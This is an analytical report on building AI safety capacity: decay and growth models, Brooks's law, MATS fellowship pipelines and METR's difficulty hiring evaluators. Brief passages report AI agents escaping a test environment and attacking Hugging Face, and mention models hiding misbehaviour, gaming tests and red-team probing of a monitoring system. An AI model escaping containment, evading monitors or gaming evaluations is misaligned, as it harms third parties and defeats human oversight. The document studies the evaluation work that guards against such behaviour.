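# What preparedness capacity for AI safety consists of

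## What capacity is and how its parts can be compared

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or the systems' own behaviour. Much of the daily work is evaluation, which means structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Companies, government institutes, universities and a few nonprofits do this work. An accident or an unexpectedly strong model can multiply the demand for it within weeks, so most of what will help has to exist beforehand.

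Capacity is the name for that existing supply: the people, organizations, tools, written knowledge, networks and trust available for safety work at a given moment. Some practitioners prefer the word preparedness. Chris Painter is president of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, and he has described it as "humanity's preparedness team", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. An example of each of the six parts:

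- Trained people: a researcher who can tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the test software broke.
- Organizations: a nonprofit with a payroll, a lawyer, computing accounts and a settled way of checking its own results.
- Research tools: a task suite, which is a fixed set of test tasks on which evaluators score one model after another.
- Written knowledge: a report that explains how to run a test, in enough detail for strangers to repeat it.
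- Professional networks: an evaluator who knows which engineer at which company to ring on a Saturday.
- Institutional trust: a company's willingness to show outsiders its internal records, and the public's willingness to believe what the outsiders then report.

An organization seems to be more than its people and files, so it should be listed as a separate part of capacity. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Frederick Brooks (1995), who helped manage the development of IBM's Operating System/360 in the 1960s, recalled perhaps half a dozen attempts to move a software project from one laboratory to another. None succeeded. The receiving team in effect started over every time, although it had good documentation, some well-advanced designs and even a few people from the old team. The sample is small and comes from one man's memory, but something other than staff and documents was lost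 in those moves, and Brooks thought it was the way the old team had grown together.

The list leaves out money because funders use it to enlarge the six parts. The parts differ greatly in how well and how soon they respond to spending.

### Stocks and flows

Each part is a stock, meaning a quantity that accumulates over years and exists in some amount today regardless of current spending. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, compare a firm's technical know-how to water in a bathtub. Current research spending is the tap, and a leak represents know-how losing its value. A firm can raise its spending immediately, but its know-how takes longer to build up and declines if the spending stops.

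They wanted to explain why some firms stay ahead of their rivals for years. Part of the answer, they argued, is that firms can't buy certain assets. A firm can rent labour or buy machines, but it has to build a reputation for quality, the loyalty of its dealers or the skills peculiar to its own business through a long run of consistent policy. The leading firm benefits because its rivals can only copy these assets slowly. For a safety funder, the rival's position is the relevant one, because anyone who starts to build safety capacity after an accident faces the same delay.

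### Early work and late work

If capacity takes years to build, people must decide when to build it and when to do the research itself. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) considered a version of this question for threats to humanity's survival, with AI as his main example.

His case for waiting rests on what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing clearly what a threat will look like when it is still far off. Suppose a researcher spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. It may then turn out that AI was not the main danger, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Her choice was not foolish, but its value depended on luck. People working closer to the time of a threat can better choose what to work on, so, other things being equal, an hour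 of work is worth more the later it comes.

Ord lists four reasons to start early. Course setting means finding out that an effort is heading the wrong way and turning it, which helps more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means gaining skills, influence or organizational efficiency that last and need little upkeep; a degree is more useful at the start of a career than near its end. Growth is labour that produces more labour. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much work two or three decades later, and recruitment can do far better. An early hour of recruitment "could very well" yield a hundred hours later, though growth levels off once the people who are easiest to reach have joined. Ord warns that a movement which recruits too fast may change its values or collapse. Serial depth means that some stages have to wait for others, as the second storey of a skyscraper waits for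 the first. He was least sure of this reason because the business examples he knew of lasted a couple of years at most.

He concluded from this that course setting, self-improvement and growth should come early, along with building general-purpose resources such as money and political influence, which stay useful whichever danger turns out to matter, and that specific research should come later. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. Both figures are judgements with no data set behind them.

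A reader replied the next day on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ord had posted the essay. The reader argued that a movement needs something to form around, and that interesting research attracts people who care about research, while talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk. Concrete work also teaches things that planning alone will not. Because movements disband and people lose interest, the reader also saw some value in using labour while it is available. Ord had already conceded part of this, writing that early research might be needed for information, for academic credibility and to keep supporters engaged. He counted all of these uses as forms of course setting or growth.

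Much of the training for AI safety work happens through direct work. Nobody becomes a trained evaluator, for example, without evaluating something. If a plan called for ten years of capacity building before any research, its recruits would have no research experience when the research began.

In a more formal reply from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out that nobody knows when the work has to be ready. He compared worlds where human-level AI comes within two decades with worlds where it comes in the five decades after that. He argued that when a problem's difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. One more unit of work then raises that chance roughly in proportion to 1/x, where x is the total effort before the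 deadline. An earlier deadline leaves less time for work, so x is smaller and each unit raises the chance more.

Cotton-Barratt then put in median guesses from researchers at the institute. They guessed that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the late problem would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these makes work on the early scenario about three times as valuable. A second version of the model assumed that work done today leads to more work later, and it made work on the late scenario 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. The guesses varied widely (from 1.4 to 30 for the resource ratio), and Cotton-Barratt was hesitant to take the output at face value. The reversal is more useful than either figure because it shows that the comparison depends heavily on whether early work leads to more work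 later.

Ord's view has changed since 2014, when he was working with expert surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gave a median date of 2038 for AI with transformative effects, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He now thinks that safety and governance are probably more neglected than they will be later, which raises the value of doing direct work now. He also defends slow projects such as founding a field, starting an organization or training promising students. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. His 2014 figure of "less than a tenth" applied to narrow research aimed at a distant and unclear target, not to people, organizations or influence. The penalty for such research should be smaller now that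 the target is closer.

### The stock equation

Ord's categories become easier to compare when they share one line of arithmetic:

K(t+1) = (1 − d + g)K(t) + I(t)

K(t) is the amount of some part of capacity in year t. The decay rate d is the share of it lost each year through disuse, departures or neglect. The rate of self-produced growth, g, is the share that the existing stock adds to itself each year, as when trained people train others. Investment, I(t), is the new units added by outside spending in year t. Growth in Ord's sense corresponds to a high g, while what he calls self-improvement, which lasts with little upkeep, corresponds to a low d.

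Suppose a funder builds 100 units and then stops paying, so that I is zero. The rates below are invented to show the mechanism.

| Year | 5% decay, no growth | 50% decay, no growth | 20% net growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 50 | 120 |
| 2 | 90 | 25 | 144 |
| 3 | 86 | 13 | 173 |
| 4 | 81 | 6 | 207 |
| 5 | 77 | 3 | 249 |

With no further investment, 100 units become 77 after five years at 5% annual decay, 3 at 50% decay, and 249 at 20% net growth. Net growth of 20% means that g exceeds d by 0.20, for instance 25% growth against 5% decay. Without self-produced growth, a stock holds steady when investment equals d times K, so 100 units need 5 new ones a year at 5% decay and 50 at 50% decay. A part that loses half its stock each year can hardly be stockpiled for later and has to be renewed almost continually.

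The equation leaves some things out. Ord's remark about plateaus implies that g cannot stay at 20% forever. Growth in one part can also depend on another, which Dierickx and Cool call interconnectedness. For example, a firm without a service network hears fewer suggestions from customers and so learns more slowly. K also has no common unit. We can count researchers, but nobody can say how many researchers a given amount of trust is worth. We can therefore compare the six parts by their rates of decay and growth, and by how long they take to acquire, but not by size.

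*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly philanthropists should spend on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Preparedness in the model depends on two stocks. "Research" covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models, and "influence" is the degree of control over how AGI is developed. Cook and Corlouer assumed that influence shrinks at a rate of 0.25 a year, a half-life of about 2.8 years, and research at 0.03. Without new spending, five years at those rates would leave about 29% of the influence and 86% of the research.

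Cook made the guesses himself and says he gave each at least five minutes' thought, and sometimes no more. His 90% range for the decay of influence corresponds to a half-life of between three months and four and a half years. The width of that range shows how little evidence he had, and the range itself is not evidence of how fast influence fades. A more robust feature of the model lets users set how well research and influence substitute for each other. When they are very poor substitutes, the best plan is to spend heavily on whichever is scarce. The same presumably holds for the six parts of capacity, since excellent reports will not get an evaluator into a company that distrusts her.

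### The price of hurry

So far this section has assumed that a unit of capacity costs the same however fast one buys it. Dierickx and Cool say that this is often false. They use the term time-compression diseconomies for the extra cost, or lower quality, of building in one year what one could have built over several. They illustrate it with a joke about a British lord whose lawn took good soil, seed, watering and mowing, kept up for five centuries. They also say that a business student may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year course, even if the school doubles everything except the time. Crash research programmes, they argue, typically achieve less than programmes that spend a smaller yearly sum over a proportionally longer period, and they cite economic studies from the 1960s.

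The mechanism is diminishing returns. Hold time fixed, pile on more of everything else, and each addition yields less. A later formal treatment, *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, derives the rising cost of speed from just that assumption. A simple cost function with this property is

c(I) = I + 2I²/K

where I is the number of units bought in one year and K is the stock the buyer already has. The first term is the ordinary price, one per unit. The second is the surcharge for hurry, which grows with the square of the purchase and shrinks as the existing stock gets larger. The numbers are again only illustrations. With K = 50, ten units cost 10 + 4 = 14. Fifty units bought at once cost 50 + 100 = 150. Five yearly purchases of ten cost 5 × 14 = 70 if K stays at 50, less than half the price of the crash purchase, and about 65 if the new units stay and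 K grows with them.

Whether buying early and slowly is cheaper than a last-minute crash purchase depends on how fast the units decay. Suppose they are needed at the end of year five. At 5% annual decay, about 45 of the fifty are left, and each survivor has cost roughly 1.5, against 3 for each unit of the crash purchase. At 50% decay, only 19 are left, at about 3.6 each, so the crash purchase is cheaper. With these invented figures, the break-even point is near 40% decay a year. Slow accumulation therefore suits parts that last, and works best for parts that multiply. At 20% net annual growth, the same five purchases would have turned into 74 units.

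The best-known explanation of why adding people in haste works so badly comes from software. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) states what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks introduces the rule with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously", but his reasoning is careful. Newcomers need training, which takes experienced staff away from their own work. The number of pairs who may need to coordinate grows as n(n − 1)/2, so a team of five has 10 pairs and a team of ten has 45. Dividing the job up again also wastes some of the work already done.

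Brooks gives the example of three people who have four months for a task that should take twelve person-months, and who reach the first monthly milestone a month late. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager needs four and a half people and hires two more. One of the original three spends a month training them, which leaves only two people making progress. At the end of that month, at least seven person-months of work remain for five trained people with one month left. Brooks estimates that the product will be just as late as if the manager had hired nobody.

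Software engineers dispute the law. McConnell (1999), who had often preached it, wrote that he no longer thought it true. An article in *Communications of the ACM* (2019) calls it an old saw but accepts the observation it starts from, that if a project needs three developers for a year, 36 developers will not finish it in a month. The law probably does fail as a universal rule, because a manager can gain time by adding people early to work that divides cleanly. But the time that training takes is still a problem for safety work, especially when demand for evaluators jumps, because the people who could train new ones are then the people everyone wants to hire to do evaluations.

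### Waiting and wearing out

A larger budget can overcome high cost but not lead time, which is the shortest period in which a part can be acquired at any price. Under the cost function above, a buyer who can pay 150 gets fifty units this year. With a lead time of L years, the I(t) in the stock equation becomes I(t − L), and money spent today adds nothing before year L. Brooks gives the standard example: bearing a child takes nine months, no matter how many women are assigned to it. He found the same limit in debugging, where one fault has to be fixed before the next comes to light. The entry on time compression in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* makes a similar distinction between cycle time and absorption constraints, which are roughly how long a round of building takes and how much an organization can take in at once.

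A single employer can avoid the lead time for training staff by hiring from elsewhere in the field, but the field as a whole can't. If a company needs someone with three years' experience of testing frontier models, it can hire her from a nonprofit next week by offering a higher salary. The field still has the same number of experienced testers, and a new one would need three years to gain that experience. People arguing about whether money can solve a staff shortage often overlook this, because each employer correctly observes that a higher salary fills the post.

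Decay also differs from obsolescence, and the two call for different treatment. Decay is the loss of a part through disuse, departures or neglect, as when an expert leaves, software stops running, or nobody remembers why the team did something a certain way. A part becomes obsolete when changes in AI systems or their risks make it less useful, even though nothing has been forgotten. Dierickx and Cool give the example of Xerox, which had an extensive service network for its photocopiers. The network was intact, but customers had much less use for it after Canon designed copiers that needed little service. The equivalent in AI is a task suite that still works perfectly but on which every new model scores close to full marks.

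Cook and Corlouer use a single rate for both obsolescence (research becoming less relevant) and decay (research being lost or forgotten). That may be adequate for a spending model, but anyone who maintains the stock needs to separate the two, because maintenance can fix decay, while an obsolete test has to be replaced however well it is maintained. One can account for obsolescence separately by multiplying K by u, the share of the stock that is still useful.

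Nearsightedness, as Ord describes it, is partly the expectation that u will be low by the time the research is needed. How quickly u could fall to his figure of one-tenth depends on the pace of change. If research loses half its usefulness each year, it falls below a tenth of its original value in the fourth year. At 20% a year that takes a little over a decade, and at 3% about 75 years. Cook guessed that between 1% and 30% of present research on language models would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050. Skills that transfer from one generation of models to the next should hold their value far better than tests written for one generation, even when both are equally well maintained.

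Demand for evaluators rose sharply in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and METR helped investigate. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Business Standard reported that month that METR was struggling to hire researchers despite having raised new money. In late September, a White House accord encouraged companies to work with outside evaluators. Only two months before the accord, evaluators had occupied a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry, according to *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story carried by Formosa Deportiva. In October, six METR researchers received employee-level access at Anthropic, according to UA.News'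 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

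## Trained people: one fellowship and one employer's search for staff

An AI safety job can draw hundreds of applicants and still go unfilled. Only a few applicants have what the employer is looking for, and those few tend to get several offers, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Newcomers usually join those few through a fellowship, which pays them for some months to do a research project under someone already in the field. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support newcomers, estimate that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026.

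MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is one of the leading fellowships. It began in late 2021 as a part-time project run by Stanford students. MATS has published enough about its selection, cohorts and alumni for an outsider to follow people most of the way from application to job.

### Getting in

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. In an analysis of its own selection process, MATS describes three stages. Applicants first sent in their background and motivation, and a language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum bar. A language model then graded the remaining applications against set criteria. For the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models, the grades went into a formula:

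score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was weighted 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS multiplied the research grade by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the projects on offer. Roughly the top 600 applicants went on to the third stage, where mentors read and ranked the applications for their own projects. MATS made about 120 offers, one for every eighteen applicants.

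The multiplier has a large effect. An applicant who earns 8 out of 10 on everything but comes from a distant field scores 0.5 × 0.6 × 8 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 = 6.4, while someone with 7 on everything and directly relevant experience scores 7.0. This is sensible if the aim is to have people doing good research within weeks. It also favours people who were already on their way into the field, some of whom would presumably have got there without the fellowship.

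For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS asks applicants to take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance far enough in the empirical track also take a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors may add their own interviews and trial tasks. Finally, applicants and mentors are matched using both sides' rankings.

### Thirteen months

The main programme lasted twelve weeks in summer 2026. Some fellows then get an extension of six months or more with the same mentor. These periods and the application calendar give a rough estimate of how long it takes to produce one kind of trained person.

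Applications for winter 2027 closed on 6 September 2026, and the programme starts on 19 January 2027. If it runs for twelve weeks like the summer one, it will end in mid-April, and a six-month extension would end in mid-October. Someone who applied in September 2026 would then have about nine months of supervised research experience, some thirteen months after applying. A donor who was alarmed by the events of July 2026 and gave money in August could hardly have shortened that time, however large the donation.

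A fellowship need not be enormously expensive. Each MATS winter fellow gets a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing, a total of $43,200. MATS also pays for housing, food, travel and research management. For a cohort of 120, stipends and computing alone would come to about $5.2 million.

### Who stays

By spring 2026 MATS had 527 alumni. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% were working in AI safety or security, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, a call for applications. By November the reported figure was 75% of everyone who finished before 2026. The drop does not show that people are leaving the field faster, because the second group includes more recent alumni, who have had less time to find a job.

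"Working in AI safety" is a broad phrase, though. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows whom MATS had kept on for extra training, 75% of whom had published results in some form. Within five months of finishing, 61% of the group were working full-time on AI safety. But only 6% had a post at a technical safety organization, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, and 17% had not found employment. Independent researchers may do excellent work, but an evaluator who needs ten more staff immediately can't count on them until they agree to take the job.

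The same alumni figures allow a guess at how quickly the field loses trained people. If the average member of the pre-2025 group had finished two years earlier, all of them had entered the field, and the missing 20% had since left, the loss would be about 11% a year. Some of the missing probably never took a safety job, which would make the true rate lower, but alumni who have left the field are harder to track, which would make it higher. Either way, the rate is far below the 40% a year at which slow accumulation stopped being worthwhile in the previous section's invented example, so people seem to be worth training in advance.

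### Mentors

Every fellow needs a mentor, and mentors have other jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. The first full-scale cohort, described in MATS's *Summer 2022*, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. The later counts come from MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
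|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of fellows has quadrupled since 2022, while the number of mentors has grown fourteenfold, so each mentor now has fewer fellows on average. If mentors were simply scarce, one would expect each to have more. In 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, about twice as many as took part, so there was no shortage of willing mentors, at least by head count.

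The more likely limit is mentors' time and the number of people who are good at mentoring. Mentors with full-time research jobs may have room for only one fellow. Several mentors sometimes share a project, which lowers the number of fellows per mentor without reducing anyone's workload much. At the 2026 ratio, another hundred fellows would require about 83 more mentors. These mentors would have to be experienced researchers, and teaching would take time from their own work, as it did on the late software projects Brooks described.

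The solution is for fellows to become mentors. Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS in early 2023, then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and later returned to MATS as a mentor. "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS," he says in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, an advertisement for the programme. Ryan Kidd took part in the pilot programme, sent one of the organizers a document on how he would improve it, and has helped lead MATS since late 2022.

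MATS says about 10% of alumni have co-founded organizations or research teams in the field. *Applying to MATS* reports more than 30 such initiatives, including Apollo, Timaeus and Simplex. Founders help the field grow because each new organization can employ and train more people. MATS has added a track for would-be founders and people who want to build up the field.

Suppose, using invented rates, that each mentor trains 1.2 fellows a year and a quarter of them become mentors. Ignoring mentors who quit, the number of mentors grows by 30% a year and doubles in under three years. If only one fellow in twenty becomes a mentor, growth is 6% and doubling takes about twelve years. If a quarter become mentors but wait three further years before taking on fellows, growth is about 18% instead of 30%. MATS's headline figures cover founders and people still in the field, but a funder would learn more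 about how fast the number of mentors can grow from the share of alumni who return to teach.

### What the funder found

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, and MATS is one of its biggest grantees. Asya Bergal, who works on that team, has published results from the team's 2023 survey on what brought people into the field.

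The team surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed fairly likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and training organizations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path, and 60% named at least one programme or organization that the team was funding. University groups came first, named by 82 of 329 respondents (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the effective altruism conferences (12%). Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, which was not a programme, was named by 11%. Six people (2%) named MATS, which was still small then.

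The 60% figure reflects what people in the field remember as important, and it can't be used to work out how many of them would be missing without the grants. The funder ran the survey, partly to judge its own grants, and questioned people who had entered the field or looked likely to. This left out anyone who attended a university group and then went into banking. And when one funder supports a large part of a small field's student groups, conferences and courses, most people in the field will have come across something it paid for. The open question was a good choice, since respondents could answer "my partner", and some did. I would still be surprised if the programmes had no effect.

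Overlap between programmes makes the counting harder still. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses with a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles, according to an 80,000 Hours guide. The same guide puts the whole field at "over a thousand" people in 2025. Even if the field has grown a good deal since, BlueDot's former students make up a surprisingly large share of it, and many of them must also appear in other programmes' totals. For example, Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, joined a reading group at Harvard, met Redwood's chief executive at the group's retreat, and then did MATS at Redwood, so at least two programmes can count him. 80,000 Hours deals with this by assuming that BlueDot made each person about 10% more likely to join, which would equal nearly 100 extra careers. The 10% is a guess, but it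 allows for other causes.

MATS also surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 about what they gained from the programme. Better research or technical skill was credited by 32 respondents, a stronger CV by 30, professional connections by 24 and a mentor's reference by 21. According to the written summary, connections and credentials dominated and skill trailed, but the counts support this only if the CV, connections and references are added together. I wouldn't rely on the ranking, because the sample was 123 self-selected respondents, strongly skewed towards the successful. Still, while a CV and a reference don't make anyone better at research, they help employers find people who are already good, which is useful when employers complain that they can't.

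### Training the other side

Some people trained by safety programmes end up making AI more capable. Critics argue that the AI safety field has, on balance, sped up AI development, for instance by drawing attention to how valuable the technology could be. If they are right, training more people might do harm.

MATS's alumni data give two different ratios of people in capabilities work to people in safety work. One reading of its 2024 alumni analysis, which leaves out independent researchers, gives about three to a hundred. Longer-running career data give one to eight. At one to eight, the programme does net good if a capabilities researcher does less than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. At three to a hundred, the break-even point is about 33 times.

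Defenders argue that each graduate who goes into capabilities work should do little harm because the field is already crowded. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, even a programme that sent half of its 1,000 graduates into capabilities and the other half into safety would improve the ratio from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. This is a fair point about ratios, but it assumes that the ratio is what matters. If faster progress mainly brings the deadline forward, 500 extra capabilities researchers leave everyone less time, and the better ratio may not make up for it.

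A more serious difficulty is that an average over alumni may miss most of the effect, in either direction. People worried about AI risk helped to start some of the companies that now build frontier models, and one such founder could outweigh hundreds of ordinary alumni. People on Bergal's side of the argument reply that anyone who blames the movement for these companies must also credit it with most of the early warning about AI risk. That is reasonable, but it leaves the overall effect about as uncertain as before.

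The second difficulty is classification. A safety researcher at OpenAI makes OpenAI's models more dependable, which helps the company sell them, so her work could be counted as safety or as capabilities. In MATS's 2025 survey, all 15 respondents from one cohort are listed under AI safety organizations, and 87% of them are also listed under frontier companies. Either the categories overlap almost entirely or the coding went wrong. The eight-to-one figure will reassure readers who think safety work inside the companies is mostly good, but anyone who thinks it mostly helps the companies move faster will want a different count, which can't be calculated from these data.

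### A useful year and a senior decade

People who recruit for the field often report that newcomers, even some university students, become useful in less than a year. Kaufman, for example, took time off from his degree to stay at Redwood after MATS and has worked there since. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had three weeks to learn the material for a machine-learning course at Redwood before he helped teach it.

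Hobbhahn also moved into safety work quickly, in about a year, after about seven years of preparation. Somebody handed him a book on the dangers of superintelligence in his first week at university, in 2015. He then took degrees in cognitive science and computer science, followed by a master's in machine learning. He began safety research on the side in 2022, joined MATS partway through a PhD, and was founding an organization soon after MATS in 2023. "Useful within a year" is often true of people like him, but I think it describes only the last stage of their preparation.

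People can also be useful before they are ready for senior roles. A junior evaluator can run tests that somebody else designed, but someone more senior has to decide which tests are worth running, notice when a result is too good to be true, and tell a company that its risk report is wrong. 80,000 Hours says that the field has many early-career people and few experienced managers, and that experienced staff sometimes have to manage even when they are better at other work.

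The field's rapid growth explains a good part of this. It had a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025, which 80,000 Hours gives as growth of 3,000%. Spread evenly, that is about 54% a year. In a field growing at that rate, at most 28% of people can have three years' experience and at most 12% can have five, however good the training is. Departures among experienced people lower both shares. No more than the original few dozen can have worked on AI safety since 2017.

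Managers can come from other fields. Someone who has managed chemists or programmers well already knows how to manage, which is much of what the job requires, but still has to learn about AI safety. 80,000 Hours encourages such people to move into the field.

Support staff are even scarcer. Kairos and Constellation estimate that there will be only about 300 fellows in all other kinds of work in 2026, compared with the 2,000 expected in research. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of a policy fellowship while getting only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it.

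### Forgetting, and knowing the wrong things

Trained people can lose their skills without leaving the field. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles on what happens to trained skills that people stop using. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average performer to around the bottom tenth of the original group. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

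Skills fading from disuse is hardly a concern for a working evaluator, who practises every day, but it would be for a reserve. A government might, for example, keep a list of former fellows, now in ordinary software jobs, whom it could call up after an accident. They would still program well because they do it constantly, but after a year or two they might be much worse at recognising when a model is gaming a test. A short refresher course each year would probably be a cheap way to limit that loss. The size of the loss is uncertain, because a skill learned in a brief course and then dropped may fade faster than one used for years.

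For people who stay, the larger concern is that their skills go out of date. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how the skills employers ask for had changed in each occupation. Skills changed fastest in technical occupations. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large pay advantage that shrinks quickly over their careers, and they tend to move out of the fastest-changing jobs as they gain experience. The paper's explanation is that new graduates arrive with the latest skills while older workers' skills lose value.

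The direction surely carries over to AI safety, where the systems under study change several times a year, but the rate does not. Advertisements record what employers request rather than what workers can do, and the data end before today's AI systems existed. Experienced evaluators should also hold their value better than the earnings figures suggest. Knowledge of a particular tool may be worthless in two years, but the habit of checking whether a score measures what it appears to measure should stay useful for several generations of models. Fellowships teach both the tools and the habit. Newcomers' skills could also lose value if AI systems come to do the same work better, which some people in the field expect to happen to many of those now starting out.

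### Seventy-one million dollars and thirty-five people

METR found it easier to raise money than to find staff. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) told donors that METR could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, or $15 million in total. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months.

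METR had about 35 employees that month. If every one of them earned $503,000, the highest salary in its job listings at the time, their salaries would total $17.6 million a year, and the new commitments would cover four years of salaries. METR has other costs, and a commitment may arrive in instalments, but AI companies have given it access to models and computing credits, according to its website. Even allowing for these factors, METR had money for many more people than it employed.

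Beth Barnes, who founded METR in 2022 after leaving OpenAI and is its chief executive, told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger. She said it had raised the money it needed but was limited by the number of people available. A Chinese summary of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), was published on 3 August; its title means roughly that half a million dollars a year can't fill the posts.

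Business Insider's reporter was in METR's Berkeley office for this conversation on the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The shortage Barnes described therefore existed before the rush for evaluators began, and the rush made it visible.

If METR can't hire at $503,000, an economist may say it should offer more, and it may have been doing that. By 2 September it was advertising a post in cyberforensics, which involves reconstructing what happened in a computer break-in, at $402,048 to $578,583, according to *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile commentary (Ottenheimer, 2026). OpenAI advertised a safety research post at $295,000 to $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. METR, a nonprofit, was thus already advertising a higher salary range than OpenAI, although AI companies can pay some employees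 millions in total. A still higher offer might well bring METR the next person it wants, but would probably take that person from another team in the field.

METR could hire fifty people next week if it lowered its standards, but it chooses not to, and its recent work shows why. Between late September and early November 2026, it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, testimony to the US Senate, an essay on AI systems that hide misbehaviour, two reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk report, and the results of a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. For that test, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks looking for ways around the monitoring system, and a beginner could not have replaced either of them. In October, six METR researchers moved into Anthropic's offices, about a sixth of the staff METR had in August.

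So "talent, not money" means a shortage of people who can work alone on confidential material and be right. The shortage may also extend beyond researchers. Ottenheimer points out that the cyberforensics advertisement appeared in the same week that METR disclosed the theft of a key to its AI accounts. Somebody had used the key to spend roughly $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. METR believes that the thieves reached no sensitive information. Still, METR has 35 people working for governments, companies and (by its own account) religious groups, and it probably also lacks staff for routine work such as checking bills.

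### New people or moved people

When METR fills a post, the field grows immediately only if the new hire comes from outside it. If she comes from another safety nonprofit, her old employer will usually want to replace her and may hire from a third organization, which then has a vacancy too. If every organization in the chain fills its vacancy, the last one hires someone new to the field. The field then has one more person, but that person is a beginner, and the team that lost its expert has a gap for a year or more. A headcount of the field would show steady growth even while every employer felt short of experienced people.

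METR's leadership says it watches for this when hiring and doesn't want to pull people away from other good work. It estimates that only two or three of its staff were working full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. A critic who went through the staff list recognized about half of the names as people who had been around the field for four to eight years, as students, grantmakers, interns or researchers, and thought most of them would otherwise be doing related work. METR conceded that its first wording had been too strong, and went through the names. Several had never held a full-time safety job. One came straight from an undergraduate degree, and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science.

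Both counts can be right, because they measure different things. METR took few people out of existing full-time technical jobs, so its hiring did relatively little damage to other research teams. But it also drew heavily on people already introduced to the subject, and to that extent it used up a supply of candidates that others had built.

Unlike METR's recruiters, Bergal thinks that many of the people whom METR, Apollo, Redwood and similar organizations are about to hire would do more good by founding or helping to lead a training programme. Her team funds such programmes, so her view is unsurprising, but she has a good case if the demand is some years off, because the benefits of training compound. She is less clearly right when an AI company is asking for evaluators this month and the person who would have started a fellowship is one of the few who could go.

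The doctoral student whom METR hired had attended summer fellowships at two AI safety institutes in 2019, three years before METR existed.

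## Organizations: the British and American government institutes

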